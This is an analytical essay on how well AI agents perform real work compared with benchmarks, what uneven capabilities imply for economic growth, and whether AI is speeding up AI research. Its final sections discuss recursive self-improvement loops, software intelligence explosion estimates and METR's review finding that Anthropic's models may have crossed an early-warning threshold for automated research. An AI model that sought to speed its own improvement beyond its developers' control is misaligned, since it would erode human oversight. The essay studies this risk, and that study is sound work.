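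OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, which could have a large effect on average success. Suppose monitoring and inference code were the only two kinds of task. If researchers had at first delegated only inference code, and later two monitoring tasks for every three inference-code tasks, average success would have risen from 25 to 47 percent without any improvement in the agents. That is nearly as large as the rise OpenAI recorded for two-to-four-hour tasks.

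Delegation is unlikely to explain the whole rise. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were delegating more long and high-level tasks than before. This should have lowered success rates, but they generally rose from January to July within several ranges of task length. METR's scores rose over the same year on tasks that users had not selected.

Agents also achieve more with help than these figures show. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, so counting only unaided successes would have cut the success rate by more than half. The higher rate is the relevant one for a researcher who doesn't mind stepping in once or twice, but not for a company that wants to run agents unsupervised.

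OpenAI's researchers evidently find the agents valuable. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of them a day at list prices. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months' access to the best agents. Respondents didn't actually have to give up any staff, and running time measures activity rather than results. Researchers also complained about the agents' poor research judgement and about "AI slop". Still, people would hardly offer to give up so much headcount for a tool that mostly wasted their time.

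### What people ask Claude to do

Anthropic has measured success across a much wider range of work. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) took anonymised records from November 2025, just before the release of Claude Opus 4.5, and asked Claude to judge how long each task would take a person and whether the attempt had succeeded. The success rate fell as tasks got longer. For requests through the programming interface, which businesses mostly use for automated work, it reached 50 percent at tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours. In the chat application it fell so slowly that the 50 percent point, 19 hours, is an extrapolation.

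The 3.5 hours is almost exactly the 214 minutes that METR measured for GPT-5, which was released that August. This is limited evidence that agents did as well in real use as on tests, because Claude graded its own work and users chose the tasks. Appel and colleagues point out that people tend to bring Claude tasks they expect it to manage. In a chat, users can also divide a long job into steps and correct each one, so the 19 hours does not measure what Claude could do alone.

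A model's success rate can be much higher when people choose which tasks to give it. Suppose an office has 100 tasks of a given length, and Claude can do 20 of them. If the staff try Claude on 30 tasks, including 16 of those 20, it will succeed on 53 percent of the tasks they try, although it can do only 20 percent of all the tasks. Scientists appear to select tasks in this way. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes an analysis of 207,049 research sessions in which scientists used Claude most where it already performed well, not on the problems they found hardest.

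People still have to check the results of the tasks they choose to delegate. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) examined more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request required more expertise. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed over 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, or about 17 percent of a 40-hour week. That is a substantial gain if the scientists are right, but people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them, as METR found when it timed programmers.

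### A gap of 33 times

Naam argues that forecasters have mistaken performance on tidy test questions for the ability to do real jobs. He uses the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the 80 percent time horizon that the models a company uses would have on METR's tests. He then divides this by the length of task at which the company's agents succeed 80 percent of the time in its own research. The ratio is 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. When he uses the original *AI 2027* scenario instead of the index, the ratios are 111 and 114.

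For the best models of 1 September, Naam's method gives a test horizon of 26.7 hours. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which means the internal horizons are about 12 and 9 minutes.

OpenAI's published success rates lead to a similar figure. If the October rates of 46 and 35 percent are treated as the rates for tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their bands, fitting METR's formula to them gives a 50 percent success rate at 2.2 hours and 80 percent at 16 minutes. The 16-minute estimate is far outside the range of the data, so its closeness to Naam's 12 minutes may be partly luck, but the gap he describes clearly has a basis in the data.

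He lists three objections to his comparison. One is that the index may be the wrong measure, and this objection is reasonable because he has to convert the index into hours. But METR's own results need no conversion, and they imply an 80 percent horizon of about 5.4 hours. That is 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so the gap is nearly as large as it was with the index.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies whose data he uses. Public tests do not show a large lead, since Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have similar scores on the Epoch index. Anthropic reports that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, but nobody can convert that figure into a time horizon. The Rundown AI explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and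 that Claude provided some of the ratings.

The third objection is that some requests are impossible. A researcher may ask for an analysis of data that turns out not to exist, or for a fix to something that cannot be fixed, and even a perfect agent would fail. METR avoids most such cases because it usually takes a task's length from people who completed it. If 15 percent of OpenAI's requests were impossible, agents would have succeeded at 54 and 41 percent of the possible ones in the two bands. The fitted curve would then give an 80 percent horizon of 34 minutes instead of 16, which would halve the gap but still leave it large.

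The choice of success threshold makes more difference. At 50 percent success, METR's figure is 27 hours and OpenAI's is 2.2 hours, a ratio of 12. The ratio is larger at 80 percent because success depends less on task length in OpenAI's data, where agents complete many long tasks but also fail at many short ones. A forecast about agents working without supervision should use a threshold of 80 percent or higher. For work that a person will check, 50 percent may be enough.

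The two sources may also measure human time differently. METR's 27 hours is a newcomer's time, and in the repairs that Kwa and colleagues timed, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's classifier estimates the time for a researcher who already knows the code, that difference could explain the entire gap at 50 percent. At 80 percent, METR's 5.4 hours would become 18 to 65 minutes for someone who knows the code. That is still longer than the 12 to 16 minutes in OpenAI's data, but at most about five times as long.

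So Naam is right that a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can take over three or four days of an employee's work. But his ratio of 33 is a less convincing measure of how badly agents cope with real conditions, because much of it could come from the threshold and from the kind of person whose time is measured.

### METR's trial with programmers

A success rate doesn't measure how much time an agent saves, because people also spend time writing instructions, waiting and checking. In early 2025 METR measured the effect of AI on working time directly, with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19 percent longer when the programmers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent.

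This result was surprising because the tools had done well on programming benchmarks. METR (2025) investigated one possible cause by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, real issues from open-source projects. Its code passed the maintainers' own tests in 38 percent of cases, give or take 19 points. Reviewers also checked for problems those tests don't catch, such as missing documentation or code that is hard to maintain, and found that far less of the work was ready to use. Someone has to fix these problems, and a programmer who knows the project may be faster writing the code from scratch.

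Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the trial with newer tools, covering more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of them from the original group (METR, 2026). The returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new recruits took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, but the central estimate for the returning group moved from a clear slowdown to a sizeable speed-up in about a year.

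METR considers even these results unreliable and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also made recruitment harder. Some participants ran several agents at once, or did unrelated work while an agent was busy, which made it hard to measure how long a task had taken.

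The tasks that developers held back could easily change the estimated saving. If AI saved 6 percent of the time on the tasks they submitted, but halved the time on a fifth of their work that they held back, the overall saving would be 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 50, or about 15 percent. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found that AI saved 6 percent of the time across all submitted tasks and 12 percent on those that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. Developers were therefore right that AI would save more time on these tasks, which supports METR's view that the trial missed some of the biggest savings. But a saving of 12 percent also suggests that they expected too much.

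Workers' own reports are far more favourable than either trial. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of the change in the value of their work was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. It could be lower because AI lets people do tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an extra dashboard, and these are usually worth less than the tasks they would have done anyway. Agents have improved a great deal since the trial's second round began, so its results are a poor guide to the speed-up in December 2026, but they are still a good reason to discount self-reported time savings.

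### Two tests of paid work

Researchers have also tried to build tests from work that employers and clients pay for, and GPT-5 scored very differently on two of the best known. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. Experts in the same occupation compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. They rated GPT-5's work as good or better about 40 percent of the time. A month later, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 freelance projects that clients had commissioned. GPT-5 produced acceptable work on fewer than 2 percent of them.

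The kind of work is part of the explanation. Many of the freelance projects involve animation, architectural drawings or video, where an agent has to use specialised software and judge the result by eye. Most GDPval tasks end in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, which language models handle much better.

The tasks also differ in size. A GDPval task requires one piece of work and comes with clear instructions and the necessary files. The freelance projects take a professional about 29 hours on average, and a client can reject the whole project because of one bad part. If a project consists of four parts the size of a GDPval task, and an agent gets each one right 40 percent of the time, it will complete 0.4⁴, or 2.6 percent, of the projects. This calculation assumes that the chances are independent, which they are not in practice, but it shows that the two scores are less contradictory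 than they look.

The same calculation shows how quickly success at whole projects could rise. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that its next major model, GPT-5.2, matched or beat professionals on about 71 percent of GDPval tasks. An agent that got each of four parts right 71 percent of the time would complete 25 percent of projects, ten times as many as before. If GDPval scores rose while success at whole projects stayed low, that would suggest that the obstacle is the type of work, or a difficulty that appears only when the parts have to fit together. Both tests leave out much of an ordinary job, including finding out what a client wants and dealing with colleagues, so a high score on either would not show that AI could replace the worker.

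### Rewriting whole programs

Agents have nevertheless completed some very large projects. During 2026 GitHub, the Microsoft company that hosts software projects, rebuilt the program that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust, a programming language. The newsletter Engineer's Codex reported in November that this took about three and a half months and that one engineer did most of the work, with a team's support. The engineer put the AI cost at about $120,000, or 15 cents a line, and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. In Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, one engineer supervising Claude moved about 535,000 lines to Rust in 11 days.

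These projects are much longer than any time horizon that METR has measured, but they don't contradict its results. An engineer can divide a rewrite into thousands of small pieces, supervise the agents and send back whatever fails. The old program also shows what the new one should do, because anyone can run both and compare their behaviour. Few jobs outside software come with such a complete description of the right result. Even in software, much of the effort can move from writing code to verifying results. This happened in eight cases in which agents updated ageing scientific programs, according to a field report from OpenAI and academic partners described in The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software*.

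The rewrites are persuasive evidence that agents can save years of skilled work under good conditions, though the figure of a year or two is one engineer's estimate. Epoch AI found a similar change in less spectacular work when it studied the code that contributors added to OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent whose source code is public. Three AI models estimated that, on a small but growing share of days, one contributor's accepted changes would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. Those estimates could be well off, but the code was at least good enough for the maintainers to accept.

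Making code easier to produce does not necessarily improve products. Narayanan observes that many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much users have gained. He argues that delegating a task is different from automating it, and that automating tasks is different from automating the whole process they belong to.

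### How far real work lags behind tests

Agents succeed less often at real work than their test results suggest, but their success rate is rising. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed half of the delegated tasks that were about 2.2 hours long without help. OpenAI's best model reached 50 percent success at that length on METR's tests between the releases of o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025. By this measure, agents' performance on real research work is 14 to 18 months behind their performance on the tests. The delay is longer at 80 percent success, where OpenAI's internal data give a task length of only 12 to 16 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's original 80 percent horizons as 20 minutes for o3 and 25 for GPT-5.

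Fitting the same curve to the March figures gives a rough trend:

| Success without help | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80 percent | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than the 3.6 months in METR's latest tests but faster than METR's long-run average of seven. The 80 percent horizon hardly changed, which agrees with Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal horizon at that level grew much more slowly than forecast between June and October. Each column relies on only two success rates, and researchers may have changed what they delegated, so these figures are only rough indications. They suggest that agents have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

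If the 50 percent horizon kept doubling every five months, it would reach one month of work in spring 2029, or in late summer 2027 on METR's faster trend. That difference of less than two years matters little to whether AI will transform the economy within a few decades. Poor reliability on short tasks matters more, because a company cannot leave an agent unsupervised for a month if it still fails at one in five tasks that take a person 15 minutes.

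## How uneven ability limits economy-wide gains

OpenAI's agents finish some research tasks that would take a person most of a day, yet they fail at about one in five of those that would take 15 minutes. Researchers call this mix of success on some hard tasks and failure on others that people find easier a jagged capability profile. Most products and services need many different tasks, so the ones AI can't do may limit the economic gains from automating the rest.

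### Hard problems and easy ones

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts found errors in all six physics benchmarks they audited, including wrong reference solutions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than 90 percent of the corrected questions when it had four attempts at each.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) collects 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. For example, one question is how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in families of four close variants, and when a model had to answer every variant correctly on every try, the five best averaged 86 percent and one of the weaker models scored only 19 percent. The best five all scored 100 percent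 when one success in several tries was enough, so they have the necessary ability but don't apply it consistently.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. Letting a model reason for longer, which has helped a lot in mathematics, improved its answers far less on images than on text.

The exam overstates how often models fail at everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one of five models got wrong in the spring of 2026. But even rare errors add up in a long process. If an agent gets each step right 97 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 20 steps without a mistake only 54 percent of the time.

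Models are also weaker at work that depends on judgement. *EuroExec* (2026) tested them on decisions that European executives face, with experts grading the answers. The best models solved barely half of even the easiest questions, and qualified people did much better.

The largest gap is in physical work. Tasks that are easy for people tend to be hard for machines, and vice versa, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Evolution had millions of years to improve walking, vision and dexterity, but never selected for solving equations. Industrial robots have welded and painted cars for decades, but in factories built around them. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) expect that for at least several decades people will keep less predictable physical work, such as rewiring a renovated building or caring for a confused dementia patient at night.

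Language models have spread least in physical occupations. In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, Anthropic found that computing and mathematical workers made up roughly 30 percent of respondents, against 4 percent of US employment, while drivers, cooks and builders were under-represented. Within a microbiologist's job, Appel and colleagues found people using Claude for half of the tasks, but not for the hands-on laboratory research that takes most of the time. These findings don't measure how quickly robots are improving, and progress in text and code is only indirect evidence that machines will soon be able to wire a house.

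### A formula for uneven progress

Suppose AI makes a share s of all work A times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, and that people can move from the faster work to the rest. Output per worker is then multiplied by

[s·A^(σ−1) + (1−s)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is near zero, the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions. If a product takes ten hours of work and AI makes half of that work ten times faster, the product then takes 5.5 hours, so the same workers can make about 1.8 times as many (10/5.5). When σ is higher, the gain is larger because customers and firms can shift towards whatever has become cheaper. At σ = 1, the formula becomes A^s.

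The table gives the results when AI speeds up half of all work:

| Elasticity of substitution | That half becomes 10 times faster | That half becomes unlimitedly fast |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1.8 times the output | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 2.3 times | 4 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | no limit |

When the elasticity is below one, output has a ceiling however good AI becomes at its half of the work, but that ceiling can still be high. A fourfold rise is far more than Acemoglu's formula, which suits small changes, could give for half of the economy. Spread over 20 years, it would add about 7 percent a year to growth. That is more than three times the long-run rate in the leading economies but well short of explosive growth, and it would last only for those 20 years.

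Further improvement in tasks that AI already does well soon stops raising output much. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, making half of all work ten times faster multiplies output by 2.3. Making that half another ten times faster raises the multiple to 3.3, and no further speedup of the same half can raise it above 4. A model that solves harder equations than its predecessor therefore adds little to output unless it can also do new kinds of work.

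### Baumol's cost disease and weak links

Spending drifts towards work whose productivity is hard to raise, an effect called Baumol's cost disease after the economist William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. A string quartet needs as many players and as many minutes as it did in the nineteenth century, but musicians' pay has to keep up with pay in factories, where each worker produces far more than before. Concerts therefore become expensive compared with manufactured goods. In the example where half of all work becomes ten times faster and the elasticity is 0.5, that half's share of spending falls from 50 to 24 percent, and the share of the half that has not improved rises to 76 percent.

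Aghion, Jones and Jones, whose model Clancy used to argue against Besiroglu, applied this idea to AI in 2019. In slides for a talk, Jones (2025) summarizes their points that AI is the latest stage of more than 200 years of automation and that its effect on growth may depend less on what it does well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

Later work calls the essential tasks weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) uses computing as an example. Each of us has about 100 million times as many transistors on the desk as people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person must still decide which one. Jones still thinks it distinctly possible that AI will speed up growth once machines can do the vast majority of the weak-link tasks.

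Jones and Tonetti calculate how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some part of the economy. Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2 percent if the elasticity is 0.5. They also consider cognitive work worth a third of GDP. Here the gain would be 50 percent with an elasticity of 0.5, but only about 19 percent with their preferred value of 0.3. (Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) gives the 19 percent as the effect of automating half of all economic inputs, for which the formula gives 35 percent.)

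These gains are small partly because Jones and Tonetti assume that the accountants and programmers whom AI replaces don't move into the remaining work. If those people could do that work as well as the people already there, the gain with an elasticity of 0.3 would be about 78 percent instead of 19 percent. In the earlier example, with half of all work and an elasticity of 0.5, output would quadruple instead of doubling. The actual gain probably lies between these extremes, since a programmer can't become a nurse in a month but might in a few years.

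The elasticity matters just as much, and nobody has measured it directly for AI. Jones and Tonetti rely on estimates of how easily capital can replace labour, which mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still. They also point to the share of income that goes to computers, which rose to about 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3 percent, although computing power has grown enormously. We would expect this if computers and other inputs are complements, because people would then buy more computing as it gets cheaper but spend a smaller share of their income on it. If AI's share of income kept rising while its price fell, that would be evidence that AI differs from computers in this respect.

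### How weak links affect growth over time

The same model can account for past growth. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most growth came from shifting more tasks to the fast-improving machines. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, the US private business sector would have lost 87 percent of its subsequent TFP growth, because the tasks people still did would have limited the gains from better machines.

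This history is uncertain, despite the precise figure, because Jones and Tonetti had OpenAI's Deep Research judge which tasks machines had taken over in each decade. If automation was half as fast as Deep Research estimated, the minimum advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

They then run two simulations of the future. In the first, machines improve as they have across the whole private business sector. Growth rises only to about 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the second, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth reaches 6.1 percent in 2030 and 9.6 percent in 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential task, though in practice something outside the model would stop growth first.

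These results come from a preliminary version dated March. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), written after a talk by Jones, puts growth in the fast simulation at 13 percent by 2040. Bayesian Investor thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine, and so expects growth of at least 30 percent by then. Both accept that the tasks not yet automated will slow growth, and much of their disagreement is about how soon machines will take them over.

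### Anthropic's productivity estimate

*Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (Anthropic, 2025) tries to estimate the gain from people's actual use of AI. Anthropic had Claude read 100,000 anonymised conversations and judge how long each task would take a professional with and without AI. Claude put the average task at about 90 minutes without AI and the time saved at about 80 percent. In one extreme case, it judged that a user took 11 minutes to develop course material that would otherwise have taken four and a half hours.

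Anthropic then weighted each task by its share of working time, which Claude also estimated, and by the occupation's wages. It assumed no gain on tasks that did not appear in the conversations. If the whole economy adopted the AI of late 2025 over ten years, US labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year. That would double its average growth since 2019.

The estimate depends heavily on Claude's judgement. Anthropic tested it on 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded their time. The rank correlation between Claude's estimates and the recorded times was 0.44, not much worse than the 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts. But this tests only how well Claude judges the length of a task, not the time AI saves, and the conversations don't show how long people spent checking or rewriting the results. Anthropic notes that randomised trials have usually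 found smaller savings, of between 14 and 56 percent, and in one case a loss.

In January 2026, Appel and colleagues revised the estimate to allow for failures by multiplying the saving on each task by Claude's self-assessed success rate at it. This reduced the gain from 1.8 points a year to 1.2 for use in the chat application and 1.0 for use through the programming interface.

They also allowed for complementary tasks within each occupation. A teacher who plans lessons faster still spends as many hours in the classroom.

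| Assumption | Chat application | Programming interface |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts succeed, elasticity of 1 | 1.8 points a year | 1.8 |
| Allowing for failures, elasticity of 1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| All attempts succeed, elasticity of 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Allowing for failures, elasticity of 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The gain is smaller for the programming interface because businesses use it for a narrower range of tasks, so more of each job is unaffected.

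Over ten years, 1.8 points a year would raise labour productivity by about 20 percent, and 0.6 points by about 6 percent. The lower figures may overstate the effect of bottlenecks, because Appel and colleagues assume that the division of each worker's time stays fixed. Under that assumption, a teacher who saves an hour on lesson plans can't spend it with students. If AI makes half of the work in an occupation ten times faster, their method with an elasticity of 0.5 raises productivity to 1.8 times its original level, compared with 2.3 times if workers can move time to the other half.

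The choice of which tasks to count has a larger effect. The 1.8-point estimate covers only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in a million conversations. When Appel and colleagues counted every task that appeared at least 15 times, the estimate rose to about 5 points a year. They treat the increase as a mechanical result of counting more tasks, and a handful of conversations is poor evidence that AI can do a task wherever it occurs. But the estimate still depends at least as much on the range of work AI can do as on how much time it saves on each task.

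These figures are not forecasts, because they assume universal adoption, which could take much longer than ten years, and no improvement in AI after 2025, an assumption that is already out of date. Even if everyone had used them, 2025 models would not have transformed the economy. Growth would have been about 7 percent a year for a decade under the looser count and less than 4 percent under the stricter ones.

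### Whether the bottlenecks will last

The usual reply to weak-link models is that bottlenecks move as AI improves. SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning and trick questions, was designed so that ordinary people would beat the best models. Nine people averaged 83.7 percent on it, and for a time the highest model score was Claude Fable's 81.9 percent. The claim that people outperform every model is now crossed out on the test's website. Nine people are a small sample, but a test built around a known weakness did not stay difficult for long. In Anthropic's survey, more than a third of Claude users expected similar progress in their own jobs, with AI able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. As frequent users, they may be more optimistic or better informed than other workers.

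Coey (2026) adds in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that developers will work hardest on the bottlenecks that limit output, because that is most profitable. Jones and Tonetti's model leaves this out: a new idea raises productivity across all tasks in a fixed pattern, so nobody can aim research at a bottleneck. But companies had the same incentive throughout the twentieth century, and US growth stayed near 2 percent. Coey's objection therefore changes the forecast only if AI is better than earlier technologies at removing bottlenecks. He thinks it may be, because in software AI already resembles a digital worker that firms can copy.

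AI may also help people with the tasks it cannot do alone. A language model can't rewire a house, but it can help an electrician find the fault. Small improvements on these tasks add a lot to output once the rest of the work takes almost no time. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited speed at half of all work raises output to four times its original level, which is the most that progress on that half alone can achieve. If the other half then became 50 percent faster, output would reach six times its original level.

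Firms can also redesign work around the tasks that remain. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that has gone unusually far in doing this. By August 2026, interactive AI agents there were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Staff produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts per person than before. But even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, so human attention became the new bottleneck. Within months, staff began to work around it by building tools to monitor the agents and summarise their work. Anthropic has more expertise in AI than almost any other employer, and few of its products depend on physical work, so this is better evidence about software companies than about hospitals or builders.

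### When the last bottleneck goes

If AI does remove one bottleneck after another, the gains may be small for a long time and then come quickly. The formula shows when that would happen. With an elasticity of 0.5, output rises as follows:

| Share of work that AI speeds up | Ten times faster | A thousand times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.5 times the output | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 2.3 times | 3.8 times |
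| 75% | 4.2 times | 13 times |
| 90% | 6.8 times | 61 times |
| 99% | 9.6 times | 586 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 1,000 times |

If AI makes work ten times faster, automating the final tenth of tasks raises output by about half. If it makes work a thousand times faster, automating the final tenth raises output sixteenfold. An abrupt jump therefore requires both very fast machines and almost complete automation. The larger figures also leave out shortages of land, energy and equipment, so they are more useful for understanding the pattern of growth than for predicting its size.

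Slow growth today is almost no evidence about whether AI will eventually take over every task. If AI speeds up a quarter of all work a thousandfold, output rises to only 1.7 times its earlier level, which is less than 3 percent a year when spread over 20 years. Growth would be this modest in those years whether AI later mastered the remaining tasks or never did. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, growth follows nearly the same path for 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or people keep 3 percent of tasks forever.

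Growth data are better evidence about timing. The faster simulation starts with growth of 4.2 percent a year, more than twice the 1.8 percent by which US labour productivity has grown since 2019. If growth is still near 2 percent in 2030, machines across the economy can't have been improving the way computers did. The share of remaining tasks that machines take over each year is a more direct test, as it is for Korinek and Suh's scenarios. Jones and Tonetti estimate that this share has averaged about 1.7 percent in US private business since 1950, and that it has been slightly lower since 2000 than before. Their data mostly predate capable agents. A sustained rise to 4 percent, the rate they find in the computer industry, would suggest that the bottlenecks were easing, possibly years before the effect appeared in output.

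## Whether faster AI research changes the picture

If AI speeds up AI research, bottlenecks could ease much sooner than the history of automation suggests. A company could use a model that is excellent at software but poor at most other work to build a successor that is better at the other work too. A narrow ability would then matter more to the economy than a broad one, and the failures of today's models would be a poor guide to how models will fail in 2030.

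Flat national productivity would also be a poor guide to whether AI research has sped up, because so few people do this research. If one worker in 10,000 does AI research and becomes ten times as productive, national output rises by less than 0.1 percent. The gain would barely appear in the statistics until other industries used the better models.

### When the feedback loop speeds up

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages:

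1. Better models supply more research labour.
2. More labour produces more effective research effort, to an extent that depends on how much computing power is available for experiments.
3. More research effort produces better models.

A loop like this does not have to accelerate. As *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out, better computer chips have long powered better tools for designing chips. Each advance also uses up some of the easier ideas, so the next one takes more work.

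A simple model shows what acceleration requires. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software efficiency is the amount of AI work those chips can do, so doubling it doubles the research workforce. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles whenever cumulative research input, meaning all the research done so far, doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

2^(1/r) / 2

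times as long as the one before. The top of the fraction is the growth in the work that the next doubling needs, and the 2 below is the growth in the workforce. The loop speeds up only if r is above one, that is, if each doubling of cumulative research yields more than one doubling of efficiency. Here are the results if the first doubling takes 12 months:

| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fifth doubling |
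|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 192 months |
| 0.8 | 14.3 months | 17 months | 24 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 9.5 months | 7.6 months |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 3 months |

Forethought, the research group where Davidson works, estimated r in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* by comparing past growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of human researchers. It found that efficiency had probably grown faster, which puts r above one.

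This estimate is fragile because computing power was growing at the same time. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that the computation needed to train a model of given performance has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012, a threefold annual gain in efficiency. If the number of researchers grew by 50 percent a year (an invented figure), r would be 2.7. But the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. If computing power for experiments grew as fast and mattered as much as labour, extra labour alone would give an r of only 0.7, and progress would slow down. If better software also reduced the computation needed for experiments at the same rate, r would be 1.4. Past trends are therefore consistent with progress either slowing down or speeding up.

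Forethought estimates about a 50 percent chance that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, about 65 percent for a loop in which AI designs better chips, and about 80 percent for one in which AI helps manufacture more of them. Loops that depend on chip factories would run more slowly.

Even in a feedback loop that involves only software, a new model can't help its developers until they have trained and tested it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that the length of this development cycle eventually limits how fast improvements can compound. However, the loop can amplify itself across a whole industry that shares its improvements, even if no single company could manage that alone.

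### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best public evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

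The public part of the case relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the estimates:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
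| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Range that would not surprise METR | 1.3 to 3 times |

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but stresses that this is very uncertain. On the main estimate, Anthropic was improving its models at about 1.9 times the old rate, and would have been improving them at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025.

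Outsiders can't check this division. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety.

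METR took no payment, and its judgement deserves weight because its staff saw the redacted data. But even they found that much of that data had several plausible interpretations. There is good evidence that Anthropic's progress has sped up, but the case that AI caused most of the speedup depends largely on trusting METR.

In a companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

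### Other readings of the trend

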